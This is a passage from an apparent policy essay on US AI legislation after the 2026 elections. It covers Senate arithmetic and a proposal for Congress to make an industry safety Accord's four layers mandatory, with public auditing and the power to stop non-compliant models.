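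New legislation will need support from both parties. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats from January 2027, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is four short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster and 11 short of the 67 needed to override a veto. Senator Ted Cruz, a leading Republican on the issue, hopes the parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

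The Accord may be the easiest place to find that common ground, because Trump and the companies have already accepted its four layers. Congress could require them of every frontier developer and extend them to internal models. A public agency would choose the auditors, set the standards and publish the results. It could order a developer to repair weak safeguards, and stop the model if the developer refused. The companies could still object to these additions, but they would have trouble opposing the controls themselves, which they called "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone" when they signed.
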